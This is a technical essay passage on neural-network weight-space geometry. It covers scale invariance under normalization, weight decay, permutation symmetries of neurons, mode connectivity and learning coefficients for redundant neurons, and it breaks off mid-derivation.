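Batch normalization standardizes one neuron at a time, using its values over a batch of inputs. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, writes the neuron's output as

$$y = g\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{Xw - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right),$$

where X is the batch, w the neuron's incoming weights, μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of Xw over the batch, and g an activation function such as ReLU. The gain γ and the shift β are trainable. Replacing w with cw, for any c > 0, multiplies Xw, μ and σ all by c, which then cancels.

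Other normalization layers differ in how many weights have to share the factor c. Roburin, de Mont-Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Perspective on Learning with Normalization Layers*, list the groups:

| Layer | What it divides by | Weights that share one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight normalization | length of w | one neuron or filter |
| Batch normalization | spread of one neuron over a batch | one neuron or filter |
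| Group normalization | spread over several channels, one input | all filters of the group |
| Layer normalization | spread over a whole layer, one input | the whole weight matrix |

These weights are scale-invariant, but the gain and the shift are not, because they come after the division. The last layer normally has no normalization after it, so doubling its weights doubles the outputs. A bias before batch normalization has no effect, since the layer subtracts it along with the mean. A bias before layer normalization does matter, and c cancels only if it multiplies the bias as well as the weights.

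Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, give a mechanical test for whether a whole network is scale-invariant. They multiply every trainable parameter by c and track the power of c in each layer's output. A linear layer raises the power by one, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and normalization without a trainable gain resets it to zero. Where two branches add, their powers must match. The network is scale-invariant if the power at the output is zero. Networks with shortcut connections can fail the test at the additions, so Li and Arora add an extra normalization layer to some shortcuts.

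The cancellation is not always exact. Implementations add a small constant to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, so rescaling very small weights does change the function. After training, batch normalization uses stored values of μ and σ, which have to be recomputed if the weights are rescaled. The largest exception is the transformer. Most current language models normalize a layer's input, not its output, so the matrix W comes after the gain γ. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out that replacing (W, γ) with (cW, γ/c) then leaves the function unchanged. As in ReLU rescaling, the change in one set of weights offsets the change in the other. The paper describes many matrices in modern language models as only approximately scale-invariant.

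### Every low-loss region is a cone

Suppose first that all D trainable weights form one scale-invariant group, as they can if the gains, shifts and last layer are frozen. Then the loss L satisfies L(cw) = L(w) for every c > 0. If a weight vector w lies in a low-loss region, so does the entire ray from the origin through w. The region is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin.

The cone's raw volume is infinite. It contains a small ball around the solution, and doubling all the weights maps this ball to another ball in the cone with $2^D$ times the volume. The doubling can be repeated indefinitely. This argument is simpler than the proof of Dinh and colleagues' theorem, where the images of a box can all have the same volume.

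Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) once and then twice with respect to w gives

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w), \qquad H(cw) = \frac{1}{c^2}\,H(w).$$

Multiplying the weights by 10 makes any minimum a hundred times flatter, and dividing them by 10 makes it a hundred times sharper. ReLU rescaling, by contrast, could sharpen a minimum without limit but not flatten it without limit. Multiplying the weights by $c$ stretches all $D$ directions, so the volume of the neighbourhood visible along straight lines, if finite, grows by a factor of $c^D$. Leaving out zero eigenvalues doesn't remove this dependence on scale. If only the direction along the ray is flat, the volume given by the ellipsoid formula still grows as $c^{D-1}$.

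### The share of the sphere

In two dimensions the cone is a wedge. A wedge of 36 degrees covers a tenth of every disc centred on the origin, and a wedge of 18 degrees covers a twentieth, so the first is twice as large whatever the radius of the disc. In D dimensions, let s be the fraction of the unit sphere's surface that lies in the cone (its solid angle as a share of the whole). Inside a ball of radius R the cone has volume

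$$V_R = s\, c_D R^D,$$

where $c_D$ is again the volume of the unit ball. The ratio of two such volumes is $s_1/s_2$ for every R, and no limit is necessary. The share s is a finite measure of the region and doesn't depend on the norm at which training happened to stop.

Any prior that depends only on the length of w, such as a Gaussian centred on zero with equal variances, gives the cone a prior mass of exactly s, so the cut-off need not be sharp.

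A cut-off works better here than it did for ReLU rescaling because multiplying all weights by c turns a ball around the origin into another such ball. Changing R therefore multiplies every cone's volume by the same factor. Rescaling a ReLU neuron turns the ball into an ellipsoid, so the cut-off removes different parts of different regions. In the example with ten inputs, the volume ratio was 512 or 1 depending on which weights were limited.

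Shares of the sphere are very small in high dimensions. A circular cone that reaches 60 degrees from its axis covers a quarter of the sphere in three dimensions but only about $10^{-64}$ of it in 1,000. As with raw volumes, it is more practical to use the logarithm.

Parameters that keep their scale need their own measure. With weight normalization, the one-neuron example becomes f(x) = v max((w/|w|)x, 0). When w is positive, w/|w| is 1 and the slope is v. The low-loss region is then a strip of width 2δ around v = u, where w can take any positive value. If we cut the strip off at w = R, its area is 2δR for both u = 1 and u = 2, so the ratio of the areas is 1 for every R. This ratio depends on measuring v, which acts as a gain, by ordinary length. If we instead measure v by length in ln v, the strip for u = 2 is half as large as the strip for u = 1.

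Gains can also make the volume infinite again. Van Laarhoven notes that in a ReLU network the scale of the hidden gains doesn't affect later layers. Multiplying all gains and shifts of a hidden layer by a positive constant c multiplies the layer's outputs by c, and the next batch normalization removes the factor. These parameters then form a cone of their own, and the measure is finite only if they are fixed, given a prior or also put on a sphere.

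### One sphere for each neuron

With batch normalization every neuron or filter has its own free factor. Split the weights into groups $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with $p_1, \dots, p_n$ entries. The low-loss region contains every combination of positive multiples of its groups, so what matters is the list of n directions, which is a point on a product of n spheres. If each group's length is at most $R_i$, the region has volume

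$$s \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_{p_i} R_i^{p_i},$$

where s is now its share of the product of spheres. All the radii cancel in a ratio.

Using one large sphere for the whole weight vector gives the same share. If all the weights are drawn from a Gaussian with equal variances, the direction of the whole vector is uniform on the large sphere, and the directions of the groups are independent and uniform on their small spheres. Whether a weight vector lies in the region depends only on the groups' directions, so both calculations give the same probability.

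The choice does matter for local measurements. Suppose two groups each have norm 0.71, so that the total norm is 1. Shrinking the first to 0.1 and enlarging the second to keep the total at 1 changes no output, but it raises the curvatures within the first group fifty-fold. Sharpness measured on the single sphere therefore depends on how the norm is divided among the groups. Fixing each group's norm separately removes this dependence.

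### Why weight decay does not pick out a solution

Weight decay multiplies all weights by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a small constant. For plain gradient descent, this amounts to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. In an unnormalized network, the penalty favours functions that small weights can represent. Scale-invariant weights, however, can be made arbitrarily small without changing the function. Halving w, for example, cuts the penalty to a quarter. The penalized loss therefore has no minimum, and the penalty doesn't favour any direction of w.

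Weight decay instead changes how fast the direction moves. Write w = ru, where r is the norm and u the direction. A gradient step with learning rate η is

$$w - \eta \nabla L(w) = r\left(u - \frac{\eta}{r^2}\,\nabla L(u)\right),$$

because the gradient at ru is 1/r times the gradient at u. The direction moves as if training took place on the unit sphere with learning rate $\eta/r^2$, the effective learning rate. Halving the norm quadruples it. Without weight decay the norm can only grow under plain gradient descent, since the gradient is perpendicular to w, and the effective learning rate falls. With weight decay, growth and shrinkage eventually balance. If G is the typical gradient norm on the unit sphere, the balance is at

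$$r^4 \approx \frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{r^2} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

Van Laarhoven derived this fourth-root law from a simple noise model. (His paper gives the effective rate as proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but his formulas imply $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.) *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) gives the same radius for noise of equal strength in all directions. In this model the final norm depends on the training settings and the noise, not on which direction training found.

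Van Laarhoven tested his theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, using a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalization. As the theory predicts, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ for ordinary gradient descent and to $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for Adam. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect, except at large values.

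Li and Arora proved that training with weight decay passes through the same sequence of functions as training without it, if the learning rate in the run without weight decay grows exponentially. For a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard settings, the learning rate has to grow by a factor of 1.481 per epoch (one pass through the data). After 80 epochs it has grown by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{13}$, and the norm of the weights is nearly seven million times as large as in the run with weight decay. Although the two runs compute the same function at every step, with 100,000 scale-invariant weights the local volumes around their solutions would differ by a factor of about $10^{680{,}000}$.

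Smaller versions of this happen in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues compared two language-model runs, one with twice the learning rate and half the weight decay of the other. The training losses were nearly the same, but the norms of the query and key matrices they tracked were about twice as large in the run with the higher learning rate.

### Sharpness and training on the sphere

Weight decay can still affect which solution training reaches, because gradient descent takes steps of finite size. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, measure flatness by spherical sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at w/‖w‖. Near a minimum the gradient is small, so weight decay shrinks the norm, which raises the effective learning rate. When that rate reaches about 2 divided by the spherical sharpness, the steps overshoot and the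 weights oscillate across the valley. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for small enough ηλ and under smoothness conditions, this oscillation pushes the weights along the valley floor towards lower spherical sharpness. In the limit of infinitely small steps the effect vanishes, and weight decay only changes how fast the weights move along the same path.

They trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, using all the data at each step. It fitted the training set perfectly after about 680 steps, with a test accuracy of 69.1 per cent. Over roughly 47,000 more steps, the spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0 per cent. Training then became unstable, after which accuracy reached 84.3 per cent. Removing either batch normalization or weight decay eliminated the pattern. This is good evidence that the solution can keep improving long after the fit is perfect. It is weaker evidence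 about volume, because the largest gain followed an instability and the measure uses only one eigenvalue out of D. The measure also treats all the weights as one group, so it too depends on how the norm is divided among layers.

Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, kept the weight norm constant by projecting the weights back onto a sphere after every step. They also set all gains to 1 and all shifts to 0, and froze the last layer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training converged at low effective learning rates, hovered around a constant loss at medium ones, and did no better than random guessing at high ones. Among the runs that converged, higher rates led to flatter solutions with lower test error. These solutions lay in different basins, with a high-loss barrier on the straight line between them.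 If the rate was lowered after convergence, the network stayed in its basin, but if it was raised enough, the network jumped to a flatter one.

Every run in a comparison had the same total norm, so differences in that norm can't explain why the flatter solutions generalized better. But Kodryan and colleagues fixed only the total norm, and they measured flatness by the average size of the gradient over batches of data, not by a share of the sphere. They considered using one sphere per group but rejected this because it would require either a separate learning rate for each group or a single rate that constrains the problem too much. In the hovering regime, the groups' effective step sizes became equal, so the division of the norm among them was not arbitrary. In the converging regime, training may finish before the step sizes become equal.

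Recent work keeps weights on spheres mainly to train large models faster. Wen and colleagues hold each attention and feed-forward matrix at its initial norm and leave gains and embeddings free. Using this method with the Muon optimizer on models of 1.2 billion parameters, they estimated that the standard AdamW would need 20 to 30 per cent more data to reach the same loss, and Muon with weight decay about 10 per cent more. *Summer-22B* (2026), on a video model, puts each neuron's row of a weight matrix on its own unit sphere. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fixes the norms but adds trainable magnitudes back. These magnitudes are ordinary parameters with a scale, so a volume comparison has to measure them separately.

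### Which measure on the sphere

Measuring volume as a share of the sphere treats all directions as equally important. Roburin and colleagues defend ordinary length and angle by arguing that neurons apply their weights through dot products and that normalization layers divide by a standard deviation, which is a kind of length. But the standard deviation of Xw is $\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. It is proportional to the length of w for every w only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

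A change of units shows how much this matters. Take a batch-normalized neuron with D inputs and two small regions of equal share, one containing functions that use almost only the first input and the other containing functions that use almost only the second. If we record the second input in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times as big, so each function needs a second weight a tenth of its former size. The functions are the same, but the second region's share is now $10^D$ times the first's, or ten billion times for ten inputs. Standardizing the inputs fixes their units but does not remove the correlations between them.

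The cut-off raises the same issue. Wen and colleagues fix the Frobenius norm of each matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives a round sphere. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) lists other methods that fix the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Cutting cones off at a fixed spectral norm also gives volume ratios that don't depend on R, but they differ from the ratios under the Frobenius norm. For example, if two 10 × 10 matrices have the same spectral norm, one that stretches all directions equally has √10 times the Frobenius norm of one that stretches only one direction. Since each matrix has 100 weights, a narrow cone around the first has $10^{50}$ times the volume of a cone with equal solid angle around the second. Wen and colleagues leave open which norm is best for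 training, and a norm that works well for training may not be the right one for measuring volume.

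## How permuting neurons multiplies every solution

Rescaling symmetries and scale-invariant weights turn each solution into an infinite family. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer adds only a finite number of weight vectors that compute the same function. This number is usually enormous, but it is the same for almost any two solutions of the same network, so reordering distorts volume comparisons much less often.

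### Counting the copies

Take a layer that computes σ(Wx + b), where the activation σ treats every neuron alike, and let V be the weight matrix of the layer after it. To reorder the neurons, multiply by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. It makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying σ, and $P^\top P$ is the identity, so

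$$V P^\top \sigma(PWx + Pb) = V P^\top P\, \sigma(Wx + b) = V \sigma(Wx + b).$$

Replacing (W, b, V) with $(PW, Pb, VP^\top)$ therefore leaves every output unchanged, as *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) also derives. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings. Different layers can usually be ordered independently, so their factorials multiply. If a shortcut connection adds the outputs of several layers together, those layers must share one ordering, so they contribute a single factorial.

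If the activation is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), each neuron also has a sign flip. For tanh, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights changes nothing. A layer of n such neurons has $2^n$ combinations of flips and

$$2^n\, n!$$

copies in all. ReLU isn't odd, but a batch-normalized neuron with a trainable gain has a sign flip whatever its activation: reversing w reverses the standardized value, and reversing γ restores it.

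The survey by Zhao and colleagues credits the permutation symmetry to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and the sign flips to An Mei Chen, Haw-minn Lu and Hecht-Nielsen in 1993. It also cites proofs that, under certain conditions, tanh networks have no other symmetries, so two such networks that compute the same function can differ only by permutations and sign flips.

Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. A layer of 512 has about $3 \times 10^{1166}$, and three such layers have about $10^{3500}$. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{35{,}000}$ for VGG16 and $10^{55{,}000}$ for ResNet50, two standard image-recognition networks.

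Six layers of 1,024 neurons have about $10^{15{,}800}$ orderings. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M, and a factor of $10^{15{,}800}$ would change that exponent by less than 0.005 per cent. The model's exact layer sizes hardly matter here, because even if each of its 31 million weights were an interchangeable neuron, there would be only about $10^{219{,}000{,}000}$ orderings.

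### A network with eight copies

Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, study a network small enough to list every copy. It has one input and two tanh neurons:

$$f(x) = v_1 \tanh(w_1 x + b_1) + v_2 \tanh(w_2 x + b_2) + c.$$

In one experiment, noisy data came from a network with two neurons, whose (w, b, v) values were (1, 3, 2) and (−2, 3, 2), and with c = 1. The prior was a Gaussian centred on zero. With all seven parameters free, the posterior had eight separate peaks, or modes.

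By symmetry, there should be 2! · 2² = 8 modes. The first neuron can be (1, 3, 2) or (−1, −3, −2), the second can be (−2, 3, 2) or (2, −3, −2), and the two can be in either order. All eight weight vectors give the same function and have the same prior density, so each mode holds exactly an eighth of the posterior probability.

Two smaller versions of the experiment support this explanation. When Egéa and colleagues fixed the biases and c at their true values and left the other four weights free, they found two modes. The neurons could still be swapped because both biases equal 3, but a sign flip would have needed a bias of −3. When they also fixed the outgoing weights, which are both 2, two modes again remained. These lie at (1, −2) and (−2, 1) in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$, and are mirror images across the diagonal $w_1 = w_2$.

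### Why the factor usually cancels

Reordering neurons only reorders the coordinates of weight space, and a sign flip negates some of them. Both preserve all lengths and angles, so the copies of a region are congruent. They have the same raw volume, and the same volume inside a ball around the origin or a box whose limits are the same for every neuron of a layer. Rescaling doesn't preserve lengths and angles, which is why the choice of cut-off mattered so much there.

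All reorderings of a region also have equal prior mass if each neuron's weights in a layer are drawn independently from the same distribution. For sign flips to preserve prior mass, that distribution must also be symmetric about zero. The usual Gaussian prior meets both conditions.

The number of copies is also the same for most solutions. A reordering gives back the same weight vector only if it exchanges identical neurons, so a layer whose n neurons all differ has exactly n! copies. Suppose two solutions have regions of volume $V_1$ and $V_2$, each repeated n! times. Then

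$$\frac{n!\,V_1}{n!\,V_2} = \frac{V_1}{V_2},$$

and measuring one copy of each gives the right ratio. (Solutions with duplicate or unused neurons have different counts, which "Redundant neurons and other flat directions that differ from network to network" takes up.)

The permutation factor doesn't cancel when comparing networks of different widths. A layer of 200 neurons has about $10^{217}$ times as many orderings as a layer of 100. Raw volumes in spaces of different dimension aren't comparable, but prior masses are. Measuring the prior mass of only one copy in each network would understate the wider network's total by this factor relative to the narrower one's. The same problem arises with other changes of architecture.

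This factor also fails to cancel if one measures a single copy of one solution and every copy of its competitor. This would happen if one compared a single region measured by Fan and colleagues with a count over all of weight space, such as Pakman and colleagues'. Fan and colleagues' network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, which can be ordered in about $10^{722}$ ways, so the comparison could be wrong by that factor. Spread over the network's roughly 235,000 weights, the error is equivalent to making the region 0.7 per cent wider in every direction, which is smaller than many measured differences between regions.

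A prior centred on a particular set of random initial weights also breaks the cancellation, because it treats neurons differently. Copies near the centre then have far more prior mass than the others.

### Where copies meet

So far the count has assumed that no low-loss path joins the copies, so that each lies in its own region.

In the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$, every path from (1, −2) to (−2, 1) crosses the diagonal, where the two neurons are identical. On the diagonal, the network computes 4 tanh(wx + 3) + 1, a single S-shaped curve. The true function is a bump that rises near x = −3 and falls near x = 1.5, and no single S-shaped curve fits it, so the two regions are separate for small tolerances.

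Suppose instead that a low-loss path leads from a solution to a point where two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias. At that point only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so we can gradually exchange those weights, keeping their sum fixed, without changing the output. Retracing the original path with the two neurons swapped then leads to the swapped copy of the solution, and the loss at each point is the same as on the original path. The two copies therefore belong to one low-loss region.

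A single spare neuron is enough to make this possible. Let a layer have three neurons, where A and B do all the work and the third has outgoing weights of zero. One can swap A and B as follows:

1. Change the spare neuron's incoming weights to match A's. This has no effect on the output because its outgoing weights are zero.
2. Move A's outgoing weights gradually to the third neuron. The third neuron now does A's work, and the first is spare.
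3. Set the first neuron's incoming weights to match B's, and move B's outgoing weights to it. The second neuron is now spare.
4. Set the second neuron's incoming weights to match A's, and move A's outgoing weights to it from the third.

The order is now B, A, spare, and the output never changed. Repeated swaps produce every ordering, so all the permuted copies lie in one region for any tolerance. With tanh, the spare neuron can also become a sign-flipped version of A, which connects the sign-flipped copies too. Zhao and colleagues attribute the general result to Berfin Şimşek and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that adding one neuron to each layer of a minimal tanh network merges all its copies into a single connected set.

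This lets the factor survive in another way. Compare two solutions in networks of width n, one that needs all n neurons and one that needs fewer. If the copies of the first are separate, its connected region contains only one of them, while the region of the second contains all the orderings. Comparing these regions favours the second solution by a factor of up to n!, but adding up all the copies of both solutions removes this advantage.

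Continuous symmetries can join copies as well. In a two-layer linear network with an invertible n × n matrix $W_1$, one can replace $W_1$ with $gW_1$ for any invertible g and compensate in the next layer. A continuous path of invertible matrices can't change the sign of the determinant, so the set of perfect fits has two pieces. Reorderings with an even number of swaps have determinant 1 and keep a solution in the same piece, while odd ones move it to the other, so each piece contains half the copies. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this fact to prove that, in such linear networks of any depth, any two perfect fits lie in the same piece after suitable permutations. Reordering the query and key coordinates inside an attention head is also a special case of that head's matrix symmetry.

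### Matching neurons between trained networks

Two training runs that start from different random weights might learn nearly the same neurons, arranged in different orders. One can test whether the runs end in the same region by finding the highest loss on the straight line between their final weight vectors. The loss barrier is this highest loss minus the average loss of the two endpoints.

The order of the neurons alone can create a barrier between two solutions. Halfway between (1, −2) and (−2, 1) in the tanh example, both neurons have w = −0.5. At x = −5, this midpoint network outputs 5.0, while the networks at both ends output 1.1.

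Two networks with zero barrier on the straight line between them share a region, but networks with a positive barrier may also share one, because a region can bend. Two groups had found low-loss paths between trained networks by 2018, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) recounts. These paths can be curved, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) stresses that they can connect independently trained networks even where the straight line between them crosses a severe barrier.

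Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the barriers between networks trained by stochastic gradient descent are mostly due to the order of their neurons. Suitably reordering the neurons should remove the barrier along the straight line between two networks. They measured how barriers vary with the network and the data, then tried and failed to refute the conjecture experimentally. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), their proof covers only two-layer networks at random initialization, before any training.

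*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that people have meant different things by the conjecture. In the weak version, every pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them, but different pairs may need different reorderings. In a stronger version, a single reordering of each network removes the barriers between all pairs. Under the formal statement, which *REPAIR* (2022) reproduces, each network A has one reordering that removes its barriers with all the other networks, without reordering the others. Any two networks B and C are then connected without being reordered, by one straight segment from B to the reordered A and another from there to C.

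The weak version alone would limit what volume can explain. If reordering A's neurons puts it in B's region, then B's region is a permuted copy of A's, and the two have equal volume at the same loss threshold. If this held for all trained networks, the volume of the full region couldn't explain why some of them generalize better than others. It could still distinguish trained networks from solutions that training doesn't find, and local measurements, such as the volume visible along straight lines, could still differ between trained networks.

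### How often matching works

Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of matching neurons between two networks. The first pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. The second reorders neurons to bring the two networks' weight vectors as close together as possible. The third, which is the slowest, adjusts the ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between those vectors. Finding the closest ordering exactly is computationally intractable for deeper networks, so the second method improves the ordering one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

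All three methods eliminated the barrier on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching did so for ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, but only in a much wider version. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) gives the necessary widening factor as 32. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight low-loss line, so the result depends on which solutions training finds. They note that the conjecture is hard to refute for realistic networks, because a failed search may have missed the right ordering among so many.

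Part of the remaining barrier comes from averaging itself. *REPAIR* shows that neuron activations vary less across inputs in an averaged network than in the original networks, and that deep in the network they become almost constant. Restoring this variation lowers the barrier, but it also changes the weights at the midpoint, so the low-loss path is no longer straight.

More recent work has not settled the question for networks of ordinary width. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found large barriers between ResNet-20 networks even after matching, both at the standard width and at twice that width. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on data generated by another network, and showed that the barrier after matching falls, rises and then falls again as width grows. Permutations may also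 be too small a class of symmetries. *BUMP* credits Theus and colleagues (2025) with finding the first straight low-loss connections between transformers, using a broader class.

Matching may be unnecessary at large widths. Ito and colleagues compared the midpoints of three pairs of networks in each setting, with and without matching. Before computing the loss, they multiplied the outputs by the best constant, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

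| Network and data | Width | Loss barrier without matching | Loss barrier with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 16× | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The table isn't good evidence that matching makes things worse, because it covers few pairs and the spread between them is large. It does show that a small barrier between two very wide networks doesn't necessarily mean they learned the same neurons. Randomly permuting the neurons before averaging also did little harm.

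Ito and colleagues attribute this to the many neurons that a very wide network barely uses. Two such networks rarely rely on the same neurons, so averaging their weights produces one network that contains both side by side, at reduced strength. This resembles the spare-neuron construction more than matching. Without the constant, the midpoint has a higher loss because its outputs are too small. One can build the constant into the last layer's weights, so a slightly curved low-loss path still joins the two networks. The effect depends on training. When Ito and colleagues reduced weight decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

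Even where such a path exists, the region around it may be narrow. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained Gaussian distributions over the weights of ResNet-20, giving each weight a mean and a standard deviation, without matching neurons between solutions. At 32 times the standard width, the network at the midpoint between two solutions' means was fairly accurate, but the averaged predictions of networks sampled around it lost most of that accuracy. The same amount of sampling did little harm at either end. The midpoint's hidden layers produce weaker outputs, so the noise had about four times as much energy relative to those outputs as it did at the ends. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint largely closed the gap in accuracy. If the region there is about half as wide in each of $N$ directions, its cross-section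 is smaller by a factor of roughly $2^N$, and the passage between the two solutions adds almost nothing to the volume around them.

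## Redundant neurons and other flat directions that differ from network to network

The n! orderings of a hidden layer's neurons cancel in a volume ratio because almost every solution has the same number of them. The exceptions are solutions with redundant neurons. If a function needs fewer neurons than the network has, many of the weights can change without affecting the output. The number of such weights depends on the function, so this freedom doesn't cancel. One explanation of why networks generalize relies on this freedom.

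### Spare neurons

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe how a wider network can compute the same function as a narrow one with one hidden layer. As in the earlier construction for swapping neurons, a spare neuron can have zero outgoing weights and arbitrary incoming weights, or it can duplicate a working neuron and share its outgoing weights. Several spare neurons can also cancel each other if they have the same arbitrary incoming weights and their outgoing weights sum to zero. For a certain class of smooth activations, Şimşek and colleagues prove that these are the only ways to add neurons without changing the function.

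Take a network with ten inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases, which has 33 weights. A function that needs only one neuron can occupy it in ten ways:

| What the three neurons do | Number of families | Free directions in each |
|---|---|---|
| All three share the work | 1 | 2 |
| Two share the work, one is silent | 3 | 11 |
| One works, the other two cancel | 3 | 11 |
| One works, the other two are silent | 3 | 20 |

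The formula in the paper gives the same total of ten. It gives 12 families for a function that needs two neurons, and six isolated points, the 3! orderings, for a function that needs all three. So the number of families changes little, and it doesn't even rise steadily as the function gets simpler. The large difference is in dimension: up to 20 of the 33 directions are free for the one-neuron function, and none for the three-neuron function. (The count leaves out ReLU, where rescaling adds a further direction for each neuron.)

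Training finds such solutions. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks of width 10 on data from a network of width 4, and all reached a loss below $10^{-16}$. Each of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose outgoing weights summed to zero. Thirty-four neurons were silent, and 54 belonged to cancelling pairs.

### Identical neurons and stabilizers

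The stabilizer of a weight vector is the set of symmetries that leave it unchanged. If the stabilizer contains s permutations, a layer of n neurons has n!/s distinct permuted copies instead of n!. For example, three neurons A, A and B have three distinct arrangements (AAB, ABA and BAA) instead of six, because swapping the two A's changes nothing. Multiplying the volume around AAB by 3! would therefore count every region twice.

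Having two identical A's halves the number of distinct copies of the solution, but it also adds a continuous freedom. We can shift any amount of outgoing weight from one A to the other without changing the function, as long as the sum stays fixed. After such a shift the two are no longer identical, so the stabilizer is trivial again.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, works out the stabilizers when rescaling is also allowed. Two neurons that are equal up to rescaling contribute a swap. A neuron whose weights are all zero contributes a continuous group, because rescaling doesn't change it. Its rescaling orbit is therefore a single point, but the set of weight vectors with the same function is larger than usual there, since the neuron's incoming weights can take any value while its outgoing weights stay at zero. Ramakrishnan proves that whenever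 the stabilizer is non-trivial, some weight vectors outside the orbit compute the same function. The converse is false, because the incoming weights of a silent neuron are free even when they are non-zero and the stabilizer is generally trivial.

### How fast the volume shrinks with the tolerance

Exactly redundant weight vectors usually have zero volume themselves. What counts is how much volume lies close to them, and singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this by shrinking the tolerance. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight vectors in some bounded part of weight space whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

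$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda} \left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number (unrelated to the earlier m, the average of x²), and c is a constant. For small tolerances, the solution with the smaller λ has the larger volume.

In an ordinary bowl, each of the N directions has a width proportional to √ε, so λ = N/2. Suppose instead that the solutions form a smooth set of dimension k, and that the loss grows quadratically in every direction that leads off it. Points of this kind are called regular. Only N − k directions then contribute a factor of √ε, so

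$$\lambda = \frac{N - k}{2}.$$

Each dimension of continuous symmetry therefore lowers λ by one half. Permutations multiply the volume by a fixed number, so they change c but not λ. An unbounded orbit makes c infinite unless there is a cut-off. With a cut-off, c depends on where the cut-off is, but λ doesn't as long as the same kinds of solution remain within it. For the single ReLU neuron in a box of side R, the area was about 2δ ln(R²/u), where δ is proportional to √ε. Changing R therefore changes c, but λ is 1/2 for every R and every positive slope u.

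In the network with 33 weights, typical solutions with two silent neurons have λ = (33 − 20)/2 = 6.5, while a function that needs all three neurons has λ = 16.5. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio of the first volume to the second grows as $\varepsilon^{-10}$, which is $10^{20}$ at ε = 0.01. The first function has three such families of solutions and the second has six permuted copies, but this difference barely affects the ratio.

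Minima with duplicated neurons are not regular points. If the incoming weights of two duplicates move apart so that their first-order effects cancel, the output changes in proportion to the square of the distance moved, and the loss in proportion to the fourth power. The region is therefore about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ wide in these directions, and each of them adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. When all three neurons are duplicates and their outgoing weights have the same sign, λ is 10.5. This is lower than the 15.5 suggested by counting free directions, but the families with silent neurons still have more volume.

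The ellipsoid formula fails for these directions because they have zero curvature but don't come from a symmetry. Their actual width is finite, so the formula is wrong to give them infinite width, and leaving them out ignores part of the volume. The volume "modulo symmetry directions" in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* leaves them out along with the true symmetry directions.

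### A linear neuron on a square

A single linear neuron, f(x) = vwx, shows what λ does and doesn't capture. Let w and v lie between −1 and 1, and let the inputs have an average square of 1, so that the loss for a target slope u is (vw − u)². The area in which the slope is within δ of zero is exactly

$$4\delta\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

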